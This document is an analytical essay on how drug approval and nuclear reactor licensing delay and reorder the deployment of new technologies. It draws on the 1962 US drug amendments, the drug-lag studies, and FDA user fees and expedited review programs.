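# Drug approval and reactor licensing as brakes on the deployment of new technologies

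## What a product licence does, and how its delay is measured

Product licensing forbids a firm to sell or operate a product until a regulator has seen the required evidence and given permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines this way. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did the same for nuclear power reactors until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Both systems hold products back on purpose, because an unsafe drug or reactor can kill people. How long they hold products back, and whether they change which technologies come into use first, depend a good deal on what one counts as delay.

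### Tests joined to a veto

Scholars also call product licensing "approval regulation". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as regulation in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Each part supports the other. The FDA can dictate how companies run their trials because no company can sell a new drug without its consent, and the trials give the FDA evidence for deciding whether to consent. Many governments also create a barrier to entry by requiring a fee or a form before a business may open, but they don't base that decision on experiments.

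Other ways of controlling risk lack one part or both. Under liability law, a firm sells first and the people it injures can sue afterwards. A firm can usually ignore published standards of good practice without losing the right to sell. Disclosure rules require a firm to hand over information but do not let the regulator stop the sale. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that required developers of certain AI models to report some test results to the government. The FDA itself inspects food but mostly does not decide whether a new food may go on sale, as Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Regulators can also use other tools alongside a licence. After approving a drug, the FDA can still demand new warnings or take it off the market.

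Carpenter and Ezell argue that most of the cost of licensing comes from the experiments, and little from the agency's decision. The regulator usually sets a higher standard for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. Drug companies also have future products to consider, and a good reputation with the regulator can shorten the wait for the next one. All of this assumes that officials can identify the product and that tests can find its dangers, conditions that drugs meet unusually well.

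### How a drug and a reactor get permission

A drug's developer first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. The developer sends the results to the FDA with a plan for testing on people, then waits 30 days while the agency checks that the plan does not expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. In Phase 1, between 20 and 100 people take the drug over several months, mainly so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and can last two years. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years, and includes the pivotal trials, on which approval mainly rests. According to rough figures in the FDA's *Step 3*, 70 per cent of drugs get through Phase 1, 33 per cent of those get through Phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder get through Phase 3. About six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing therefore get through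 all three phases. The developer then files an application containing every study, and according to the FDA's *Step 4* the reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete one. They may ask for further studies, and the developer then decides whether to continue.

Under the older US procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* reports that 98 per cent of the US plants now operating were licensed this way. The company first submits an analysis of the design and the site, including how the plant would behave in hypothetical accidents, and an assessment of its effects on the environment. NRC staff review both, an independent committee gives its own advice on safety, and a three-member board holds a compulsory public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit. Later the company submits a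 final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence, and people whom the plant might affect can ask for another hearing. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2020) also describes an alternative that the agency created in 1989. A single combined licence covers construction, and the plant may start up once the NRC has verified that it passed the inspections and tests specified in the licence. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, the NRC introduced this alternative because a company using the older procedure could spend its money on a plant and then fail to get the operating licence.

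### The parts of the deployment lag

The deployment lag is the time from a product's invention to its first permitted use. It consists of evidence time, when the developer produces the tests or analyses the regulator requires; review time, when a finished application awaits a decision; and construction or manufacturing time. In the FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case study, laboratory and animal work takes 3 to 6 years, clinical trials take 6 to 7 years, and the agency's review takes 6 to 12 months. The total is 9.5 to 14 years, or somewhat less where animal studies overlap with trials. Review accounts for 4 to 10 per cent of that total, and an immediate decision would save a developer at most a year.

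The calendar time can be shorter than the sum of the parts because some of them overlap. Under the two-step procedure, a reactor company builds between its two permits, and the second review can go on during construction. A drug company can start manufacturing before the decision if it is willing to risk losing the stock. A review can also require a company to gather more evidence, as when FDA reviewers ask for another study.

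Some of the time spent gathering evidence comes from companies doing more than the rule requires. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) reports that some companies had submitted more manufacturing data than they needed for a first trial in people, and estimates that keeping to the requirement could save 6 to 12 months, as long as an entire review. It is unclear whether to attribute this delay to the companies or to the rule. The rule did not require the extra data, but without it and the fear of a refusal, the companies would presumably not have produced all of that data.

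An average lag calculated from approved products leaves out products that companies never attempt and those they abandon. A company that expects the trials to cost more than the drug will earn does not start, so there is no application to count. Abandoned attempts are hard to interpret. An old NRC brochure mentions about 100 nuclear plants that entered licensing and did not complete it "for various reasons", which could include weak demand for electricity as easily as anything the regulator did. If companies tend to drop the slowest projects, the average lag comes out too short.

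A company may also redesign a product to get it approved. If it builds to a design the NRC has already certified, it does not have to reargue the safety questions settled during certification, so it has a reason to prefer that design to an uncertified one that might be cheaper or safer. The recorded lag would then be fairly short, but the reactor might not be the one the engineers would have chosen.

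### What would have happened anyway

Even perfect dates would give only the total lag, not the share of it that licensing caused. Measuring that share requires knowing how long the same product would have taken without a licensing requirement, which nobody can observe. It would surely have taken some time, because companies would still test some drugs to persuade doctors and avoid lawsuits, and electricity companies have their own reasons to prevent a reactor meltdown. Counting all the time spent gathering evidence as regulatory delay therefore overstates the delay, while counting only the review time almost certainly understates it. This is the counterfactual problem, and every estimate of regulatory delay depends on some assumption about it, stated or not.

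Researchers have three usual remedies. The simplest is to extend the trend from before the rule, assuming that nothing else changed at the same time. This method also needs a rule with a definite starting date, which can be hard to find. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one good trial plus confirmatory evidence. The agency's leaders announced that this would be the default only in February 2026, and revised draft guidance followed in June (Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, 2026). Yet Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies had already fallen to one in 2017. Comparing the years before and after the 2026 announcement would therefore use the wrong starting date.

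A second way to measure delay is to compare countries. If European patients get a drug years before American patients do, chemistry cannot explain the American delay. But regulators borrow from each other. The European Medicines Agency has accepted applications based on a single study since 2001, provided the result is exceptionally strong, and Australia's regulator adopted the same guideline, according to Clinical Supply Leader. Companies also plan one set of trials for several markets, so a strict regulator in a large market can slow a drug's arrival everywhere. Comparing countries therefore measures the difference between licensing systems, not the delay that either adds compared with having no licence.

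The last remedy is to compare groups of products under different rules in the same country, for example medical devices that need approval before sale with devices that do not. The economy, the courts and the state of science are then the same for both groups. But officials put riskier products under the stricter rule, and those products might well have taken longer to develop anyway. The comparison is most convincing where the line between the groups is somewhat arbitrary and the products on either side are similar.

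### Delay and reordering

A long delay does not by itself change the order in which technologies arrive. Say that inventors produce technology A today and technology B *g* years from now, and write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for their deployment lags. A comes into use in year $L_A$ and B in year $g + L_B$. B arrives first only when

$$L_A - L_B > g$$

If A's lag is 10 years, B's lag is 4 years, and *g* is 3 years, then A arrives in year 10 and B in year 7. B overtakes A because the 6-year difference between their lags is greater than A's 3-year head start. If B had been invented 7 years after A, it would have arrived in year 11, after A.

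Reordering here means a change in which of two technologies reaches use first. To tell whether a licence caused it, one has to compare the two technologies' lags with the lags they would have had without the licence. The table does this with made-up lags, keeping *g* at 3 years.

| Case | A's lag | B's lag | A arrives | B arrives | First in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 2 | 1 | year 2 | year 4 | A |
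| Licensing adds 5 years to both | 7 | 6 | year 7 | year 9 | A |
| Licensing adds 8 years to A, 3 to B | 10 | 4 | year 10 | year 7 | B |
| Licensing adds 9 years to B only | 2 | 10 | year 2 | year 13 | A |

Adding five years to both technologies' lags delays each by five years but doesn't change their order. The order changes only if the two are treated differently enough to use up the earlier one's head start. This makes the order somewhat easier to study than the delay, because an error that inflates both lags equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. When inventions come close together, as they might if AI systems produced them, a small difference in treatment is enough to change the order. A product that its developer abandons has in effect an infinite lag, so any product that does reach users arrives before it.

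### Why the order might matter

Few people mind which of two technologies comes first unless one is dangerous and the other protects against it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance for a ban to be fully effective. He thought people could still influence the speed of development and perhaps the sequence. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that would mean putting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics ahead of biological weapons.

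Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for governments and funders in *Differential technology development* (2022), and named regulation as one place to apply it. They would advance defensive technologies, safety technologies that make a risky technology less harmful, and substitutes that do the same job at lower risk. They cite low-emission energy as a case where people already manage the timing deliberately. The strategy works only if someone can both foresee what a technology will do and shift its timing relative to others, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the journal version, reaches the same modest conclusion.

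Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, why order could matter even if every feasible technology arrives in the end. He suggests that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, the great epidemics in the Americas would have been prevented. In his view, nothing in the science fixed the order in which the two arrived. The chapter also contains what is probably the most serious objection to steering technology in this way, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people seldom understand a technology's effects when they could most easily change its course.

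Licensing avoids some of that difficulty because the regulator judges an existing product, or at least a finished design, on evidence about that product. But it affects only people who apply. A group that makes a biological weapon in secret will not apply for approval, whereas the maker of the vaccine against it must. The last row of the table shows this case, with the weapon as A and the vaccine as B. The weapon still arrives first, as it would without licensing, but the time without protection grows from two years to eleven.

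## The 1962 US drug law and the drop in new medicines

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time. That year, Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug and to prove that it worked. New drugs then reached the US market at well under half the earlier rate, and economists and pharmacologists have argued ever since about how much of the fall the law caused.

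### From a deadline to a veto

In 1937, 105 people died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, an antibiotic that a Tennessee company had turned into a liquid by mixing it with diethylene glycol, which is toxic. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* traces the older law, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, to the public outcry over the deaths. The Act required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not reject the application within 60 days, the manufacturer could start selling the drug.

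Before the 1962 law, the FDA could not require evidence that a drug worked. Its commissioner later told Congress that officials had considered effectiveness anyway for lifesaving drugs, because a dictionary definition of "safe" would have ruled out insulin. Tests on people were almost unregulated. A company could send an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigational" use. The political scientist David Seidman wrote in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that, for practical purposes, nobody supervised what followed.

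Thalidomide exposed this second gap. It was a sedative that doctors in Europe also gave for morning sickness. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, thought it contained too little safety data and too many anecdotes. She declared it incomplete, which kept the drug off the market without a formal rejection. While the company was still answering her, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. More than 10,000 such babies were born worldwide.

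The drug still harmed some babies in the United States. Merrell had already handed out over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 who were reported as pregnant. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers took American supplies early in pregnancy. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, an official history from 2012, gives a figure of 17.

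Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and advertising, and his bill lacked support. After thalidomide it passed both houses unanimously in October 1962, though by then, according to the history *Orphans in the Market*, Congress had stripped out most of the measures meant to increase price competition. The main changes were these:

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
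|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and works, on the evidence of well-controlled studies |
| If the FDA does not answer | The company may sell after 60 days | The company may not sell, even if the FDA misses its new 180-day deadline |
| Tests on people | Companies supply doctors freely | Companies first send the FDA animal results and a test plan, and patients must consent |
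| Drugs already on sale | No review of effectiveness | The FDA reviews the effectiveness of drugs it cleared from 1938 to 1962 |

Critics have long called this a non sequitur. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, point out that thalidomide was an effective sedative but an unsafe one, and that the FDA could have refused it under the 1938 Act. They are right, so the efficacy requirement cannot be credited with keeping thalidomide out. But they go too far in saying that the new law had almost nothing to do with the episode. The American victims got the drug through uncontrolled testing, which the new law was the first to regulate.

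Drug applications had been getting longer for some time. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The figures are only suggestive because these were different kinds of drug, but the largest proportional increase came between 1958 and 1962, and Congress did not pass the amendments until October 1962.

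### Peltzman's missing drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a molecule not previously on the market, and left out new combinations and dosage forms of old drugs. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted a model that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand, measured by such things as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He then used the model to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 if the old relationship had continued. He attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual number to the law.

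Peltzman estimated that the law cut the flow of new chemical entities from 41 a year to 16 (Mulligan, *Peltzman Revisited*, 2021). He also found that US introductions fell by 54 per cent relative to British ones, so his evidence did not rest only on a forecast of what would have happened without the law.

The drop in new drugs wouldn't matter much if the missing drugs were useless. Congress had worried that advertising misled doctors into prescribing drugs that did nothing. If so, demand for a new drug should fall once doctors had some experience with it. Peltzman compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, either before or after 1962. He also looked at ratings by the American Medical Association. Drugs it rated ineffective were more common before 1963 and lost market share after launch, but they made up a slightly larger share of drug sales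 after the law than before it.

Peltzman therefore estimated that the law saved consumers only about $100 million a year by reducing spending on ineffective drugs. He estimated losses of $300 million to $400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and roughly $50 million from weaker competition. According to Mulligan, Peltzman equated the net harm to consumers with a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

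At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman declined, saying that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed. That was a fair answer, but it also shows a weakness of his method, because nobody can examine a drug that was never developed to see whether it would have been any good.

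### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, studied the "drug lag", the late arrival or absence of new drugs in the United States, by comparing the country with Britain, which had similar standards of medicine and did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. His 1979 article *Rx* covered nine areas of treatment from January 1962 to March 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the smaller number that reached both countries, about twice as many came to Britain first as came to the United States first, often by years.

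The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania, the 51st to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. Even drugs from American companies arrived late. The anti-inflammatory indomethacin, for example, was on sale in 14 other countries first. Wardell thought some of the missing drugs were no great loss. Many of the antidepressants available only in Britain seemed to him no more effective than the American ones, though some were much safer in an overdose.

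FDA officials told the 1973 hearings that Americans were not missing any significant drug whose safety and effectiveness had been adequately shown. Seidman observes that this was close to a tautology, because the FDA decided what counted as adequate. A year later Richard Crout, the director of the agency's Bureau of Drugs, conceded that some drugs available abroad were more effective, safer or more convenient. He called any lag in important drugs an inevitable result of the legal standards.

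The drop in new medicines was due partly to how FDA officials applied the 1962 amendments, not only to the law itself. From 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. After the agency changed its managers, approvals resumed under the same law. Wardell considered the efficacy requirement reasonable but blamed the way officials interpreted it. He wanted approval after Phase 2, with close monitoring of patients afterwards, whereas Peltzman concluded that Congress should repeal the amendments.

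The lag had grown in both evidence gathering and FDA review. Average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to admittedly crude data. By the mid-1970s, clinical testing alone took about six years. The FDA now also controlled human trials, so it could stop a company from gathering evidence at all. In 1969 the drug company Squibb wanted to test whether ordinary doses of aspirin prevented further heart attacks. By Wardell's account, an FDA reviewer kept asking for more data and animal studies until the company gave up. The National Institutes of Health began a $16 million study of the same question five years later.

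The lag also varied widely among drugs. New blood-pressure drugs waited a decade while the FDA approved drugs for other conditions, so some later inventions probably reached American patients before earlier ones. Wardell's gallstone example suggests another way this could happen. He expected a more effective and less toxic relative of chenodeoxycholic acid to replace it abroad before US trials of the original had finished. The newer drug would need US trials too, however, so Americans would not necessarily get the better one first. Neither Wardell nor Peltzman set out to measure changes in the order in which drugs arrived, and their figures are at most suggestive of them.

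### Counting deaths from delay

The most quoted estimate of lives lost concerns beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain. In November 1981 it approved another, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a published study showed that the drug reduced deaths. The FDA estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year.

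Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, multiplied that annual figure by the length of the delay. If the delay was only the seven months of 1981, it caused about 4,000 to 5,800 preventable deaths. But Wardell had pointed to clinical evidence from as early as 1974 that beta-blockers prevented second heart attacks. Counted from then, the delay lasted seven years and caused 45,000 to 70,000 preventable deaths, several times the casualties of thalidomide.

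Changing the starting date alone changes the estimate twelvefold. The larger figure assumes that the 1974 evidence was good enough to act on, and that doctors would have immediately given the drugs to everyone who could benefit. The second assumption is hard to accept because, by Gieringer's own account, doctors underused blood-pressure drugs for more than a decade after the first approvals, until a public education campaign. American doctors were also free to prescribe propranolol to heart-attack patients after 1968, although the FDA had not approved that use and many doctors were reluctant. If an average of half the eligible patients had received the drugs, the estimate would halve.

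The harm from side effects also has to be subtracted. Wardell had earlier estimated that practolol, a beta-blocker on sale in Britain, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year "if used optimally". Practolol turned out to be toxic, and Gieringer lists about 1,000 claims of injury in Britain. Wardell knew of the toxicity and thought the benefit far outweighed the harm, as it would if his figure for lives saved was anywhere near right. The beta-blocker case does show that delaying one good drug for a common disease can cause thousands of deaths a year, but the total of 70,000 is best read as an upper limit for this case.

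Gieringer also made a broader calculation, using the decline in deaths from diseases such as stroke and tuberculosis between 1950 and 1977. He estimated how much of the decline was due to new drugs and assumed that a year's delay would postpone all of that benefit by a year, which gave a loss of 37,000 to 76,000 lives per decade. He acknowledged that most of those gains came from drugs approved before 1962, so the figure estimates deaths from a hypothetical delay rather than deaths caused by the amendments.

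### Was it the law?

The number of new drugs began to fall shortly before the 1962 amendments took effect. FDA officials pointed this out in 1973, and Gieringer, a critic of the agency, agrees that the decline started some months earlier. Peltzman's averages do not show this early decline, but an average over 1959 to 1962 would conceal a fall late in the period. His averages were 39, 42 and 44 new chemical entities a year for the three four-year periods up to 1962, then 17 and 15. Peltzman knew about the early decline but replied that demand was growing, so the number of new drugs should have been rising.

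His model could not test other explanations. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that he had attributed to regulation everything that demand did not explain. Even without a new law, thalidomide could have made doctors hesitate to prescribe new drugs and companies fear for their reputations. The economist Stanley Lebergott said the number of new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Toxicology was also improving, and companies might have adopted the costlier tests anyway.

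Another possible explanation is that the easy discoveries may have run out. The 1950s had produced many antibiotics, tranquillisers and blood-pressure drugs, and the FDA's commissioner argued that few gaps remained that existing science could fill. Introductions of new drugs were also falling in England, France and Germany. Wardell called the idea preposterous because pharmacology was advancing quickly, but scientists can learn more every year while the remaining diseases get harder to treat. An earlier study by the economist Martin Baily had found signs that both depletion and regulation had an effect between 1954 and 1969. Baily measured depletion by the number of recent introductions, and when Grabowski and his colleagues extended the data to 1974, this measure no longer had a statistically significant effect.

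Britain was a better test because it had access to the same science and thalidomide had hit it harder. The three economists compared research productivity, defined as the number of new chemical entities that each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States, so the decline was roughly twice as large in the country with the new law.

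They made the comparison more formal with an equation of this form:

$$\log\left(\frac{N_t}{E_t}\right) = a_0 + a_1 D_t + \text{time trend}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of new chemical entities that US firms discovered and introduced in year *t*, and $E_t$ is their research spending about five years earlier. $D_t$ is 0 through 1961 and 1 afterwards, so $a_1$ measures a one-off shift at the time of the law. For the years after 1960, the equation uses Britain's time trend, a decline of about 15 per cent a year, which assumes that American productivity would have fallen just as fast without the amendments. The estimate of $a_1$ was −0.85. Since $e^{0.85}$ is about 2.3, by this estimate the law made each new drug about 2.3 times as expensive to develop. Other versions of the equation lowered the figure to about 1.8.

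For a fixed research budget, a cost increase of that size means 44 to 57 per cent fewer drugs, not far below Peltzman's 60 per cent. Yet Grabowski and colleagues attributed only a little over a third of the total rise in costs to regulation, and the rest to the trend that the United States shared with Britain. On these figures, the law was a major cause of falling productivity but probably not the largest.

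The estimate was meant to err on the low side. Britain set up its own safety reviews in 1963, and British firms that hoped to sell in America had to meet American standards, so regulation caused some of the British decline. The estimate attributes all of that decline to other causes, and so understates the American law's effect. American rules also reduced the number of American discoveries on sale in Britain, which makes the parallel fall in European introductions weak evidence for depletion. But the estimate uses only two years of British productivity data from before 1962. If 1960 and 1961 were unusual years in either country, the simple comparison of the sixfold and threefold declines would be inaccurate.

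Other economists at the time were divided. Gieringer reports that Steven Wiggins found that regulation had reduced introductions by 60 per cent. Wiggins used only data from the 1970s, so his estimate did not depend on what happened around 1962. Seidman records that an economist on the staff of a federal review panel found the evidence insufficient for a firm judgment about the amendments' overall effect on consumers. The lag behind Britain is well established. The law very likely reduced the number of new drugs, but it could account for anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the fall.

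### What the law bought

The missing drugs do not seem to have been mostly worthless. Between 1957 and 1961 companies introduced 233 new chemical entities, which together took 20 per cent of the prescription drug market. The 76 introduced between 1967 and 1971 took 5.5 per cent. In both periods the average was a little under 0.1 per cent of the market per drug. If the law had kept out only the failures, the average new drug should have sold better afterwards. Peltzman compared the effect to "an arbitrary marketing quota" on new drugs. FDA officials replied that the number of truly important drugs had held steady, but that number depends heavily on who decides which drugs are important.

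Sales are a poor guide to medical value, though. Companies once made fortunes from patent medicines that did nothing or did harm, and a doctor who sees a patient recover cannot easily tell whether the drug was responsible. In a review of older drugs ordered by Congress, the FDA had by 1984 judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. That is a much higher share of ineffective products than Peltzman found among new chemical entities, where it was less than a tenth. The two results are compatible because the FDA reviewed all kinds of products, including the combinations and reformulations that Peltzman left out. The efficacy rule probably did more good among combinations and reformulations than among new molecules.

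The safety benefits are harder to credit to the 1962 law. Gieringer estimates that approving thalidomide might have led to 10,000 to 19,000 more victims in the United States, but the 1938 Act had already given Kelsey the power to hold the drug back. More testing might not have revealed the danger, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show it. Americans were protected mostly by waiting while people elsewhere took the drug. That protection depends on other countries being less cautious, because if they had all waited, nobody would have discovered the danger.

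The same is largely true of the asthma inhalers that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and other countries in the 1960s. No company had applied to sell the concentrated version in the United States, and trials would probably have missed the danger because it came from overuse at home. Hooper and Henderson say they know of no published study showing that drugs have become safer since 1962. Such a study would be hard to do because both the drugs and the methods of detecting harm have changed so much.

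The law's most lasting benefit may be the controlled trial. Before 1962, much of the evidence companies sent to the FDA consisted of testimonials from doctors. Afterwards, companies had to compare patients who got a drug with similar patients who did not, and the results were useful to doctors well beyond the United States. The economist James Jondrow calculated that the efficacy requirement was worth more to consumers than the extra testing cost, but he left out the losses from delay. Peltzman counted the delay but valued drugs by what people paid for them, which gives little weight to finding out whether they work. Even the estimates of lives lost because beta-blockers were approved late rely on trials that showed the drugs saved lives.

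## User fees and priority review: how the FDA came to rank its queue

In 1983 the FDA took more than three years to review a new drug, up from 27 months in the late 1960s. By 2017 it took less than a year, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow et al., 2020). In between, Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviews, and the agency promised deadlines in return. The agency also created expedited programs for drugs against serious diseases, so how long a drug waited came to depend partly on how much patients needed it.

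### AIDS and the 1992 bargain

In the 1980s people with AIDS usually died within a couple of years of diagnosis, so a drug that needed eight years of trials and review would come too late for them. The FDA could act quickly when the evidence was overwhelming. In a 1986 trial of the antiviral drug AZT, 19 patients died on the placebo and only one on AZT, and the researchers stopped the trial early. The agency approved AZT in March 1987 without waiting for a Phase 3 trial.

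Activists wanted the same speed for other drugs. In October 1988 more than a thousand supporters of ACT UP, an AIDS protest group, blockaded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland for a day. Later that month the agency issued rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after Phase 2, much as Wardell had proposed. Officials had begun work on the rules that summer, so the protest was not the only cause. Some activists later decided that approval had become too fast. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, urged the FDA not to approve the HIV drug saquinavir until a larger trial had shown whether it helped patients.

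The 1988 rules did little about the shortage of reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA when they apply, and the agency spends the money on reviewing drugs. Congress required the fees to add to the agency's ordinary budget, not replace it. In exchange, the FDA agreed to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 per cent of priority ones within six, and later cut the standard target to 10 months. A decision can be a refusal or a request for more data.

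Companies supported the law because a successful drug can earn far more in a few extra months on the market than the fee costs. Darrow and colleagues report that the fees averaged $66 million a year in 1993–1997 and $820 million in 2013–2017. By 2018 they paid about 80 per cent of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs. Critics worry that an agency so dependent on the industry will try to please it. A company owes the application fee whether or not it gets approval, which removes the most direct incentive to approve drugs. But the FDA also negotiates its targets with the industry every five years before Congress renews the law.

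### What each fast lane shortens

The lanes overlap, and one drug can use several of them.

| Fast lane | Since | Which drugs qualify | What changes | Stage shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | 1992 | Those that would be a significant improvement for a serious condition | The target for a decision is 6 months instead of 10 | Review |
| Accelerated approval | 1992 | Those for serious conditions that promise an advantage over existing treatments | The FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, and the company confirms the benefit later | Evidence before approval |
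| Fast track | 1997, building on the 1988 rules | Those that might meet an unmet need in a serious condition | The company gets more meetings and can submit its application in parts | Mainly evidence, sometimes review |
| Breakthrough designation | 2012 | Those with early results in patients suggesting a substantial improvement | Senior FDA staff give intensive advice on the remaining trials | Mainly late trials, sometimes review |

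Priority review saves about four months. For most new molecules, the review clock now starts after a 60-day check of the application, so the actual waits are closer to eight months for priority review and twelve for standard review. The difference can change which of two drugs reaches patients first, but only if the companies apply within four months of each other.

Accelerated approval can save much more time because it allows a company to apply using evidence from a surrogate endpoint. This is a measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood, that researchers expect to predict longer life or better health. It often changes years before enough patients have died or recovered to show whether a drug provides those benefits, so the company can apply that much earlier. Surrogates also affect which drugs companies develop, most clearly in cancer.

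Fast track is probably the weakest of the four. Its main formal benefit is "rolling review", in which FDA staff start reading parts of an application before the company has finished the rest. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that companies seldom use it.

Congress added a more unusual route to priority review in 2007. A company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected tropical diseases also gets a voucher for priority review of another drug, and may sell the voucher. One sold for $350 million in 2015, which gives some idea of how much a review four months shorter can be worth. The voucher rewards useful research, but it can also move an unremarkable drug with good sales prospects ahead of a more important one.

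### Did the important drugs come first?

Important drugs were already reaching the market sooner than other drugs before user fees. Dranove and Meltzer (1994), in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, measured the time from a drug's first patent application anywhere in the world to its approval by the FDA. The average had risen from 3.5 to 13.5 years since the 1962 amendments, but they found that companies developed more important drugs faster and the FDA approved them faster. The paper appeared two years after the user-fee law, so its results mostly describe the period before it.

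This weakens the estimates of harm from the drug lag, because multiplying the average delay by the value of a good drug overstates the loss if valuable drugs wait less than average. Dranove and Meltzer concluded that others had probably overstated the costs of approval lags. Their result is also some of the best evidence that drugs arrived in a different order from the one in which companies patented them. Licensing may not have caused all of the difference, because companies have their own reasons to hurry drugs they expect to sell well. Dranove and Meltzer expected both FDA policy and company incentives to favour important drugs.

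The user-fee law sped up reviews, but drugs still took about eight years to get from the first authorised human testing to approval. Darrow and colleagues found that this total hardly changed between 1983 and 2017. If review fell from more than three of those years to less than one, the testing before it must have grown from under five years to over seven.

Bigger trials don't seem to be the reason, since the median number of patients studied rose only from 774 for drugs approved in 1995–1997 to 816 for those approved in 2015–2017. One possibility is that companies turned to diseases whose patients are harder to find. Drugs designated under the Orphan Drug Act, which rewards companies for treating rare diseases, rose from 18 per cent of approvals in 1984–1995 to 41 per cent in 2008–2018. Another is that FDA advice during the trials now settles questions that reviewers used to raise afterwards,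 so part of the review has moved earlier. Without the faster reviews, the total might have reached ten years.

Most new drugs also came to use the fast lanes. In 2018, 48 of the 59 new drugs, or 81 per cent, had used at least one. In 2025, 33 of 46 had, or 72 per cent, according to *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials*, a statement to Congress by a Harvard researcher (Hwang 2026). When most drugs use a fast lane, it can do little to put them ahead of one another, and mainly separates them from the minority in the ordinary queue.

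The drug lag behind other countries has reversed. Hwang reports that 32 of the 46 new drugs of 2025 won approval in the United States before any other country, and that the FDA was first to approve 80 per cent of new cancer therapies between 2007 and 2020. Hwang gives the FDA's expedited review programs part of the credit. But the United States is also the most lucrative market for medicines, so companies have a reason to apply there first whatever the FDA does.

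### Faster trials without a measured loss of safety

Chandra and colleagues made the most careful attempt to test whether one of these programs, breakthrough designation, shortens drug development. The FDA gives the designation to drugs that already look unusually good, so simply comparing them with other drugs would mislead. The researchers collected all 396 drugs based on new molecules that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2018, and used a matching algorithm to find older drugs that resembled the later breakthrough drugs. They then used a difference-in-differences method, comparing how development times changed after 2012 for breakthrough-like drugs with how they changed for the rest.

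Breakthrough drugs spent 24 per cent less time in the last stage of clinical development, averaging 32.9 months, which implies a saving of very roughly ten months. The designation does not lower the standard of evidence. Companies seem to have saved the time by running less complex trials, not smaller ones, which fits with the advice FDA staff give them on what to measure, which patients to study and which treatment to compare the drug with. This is a rare case of a regulator shortening the time it takes to gather evidence by helping companies avoid unnecessary work.

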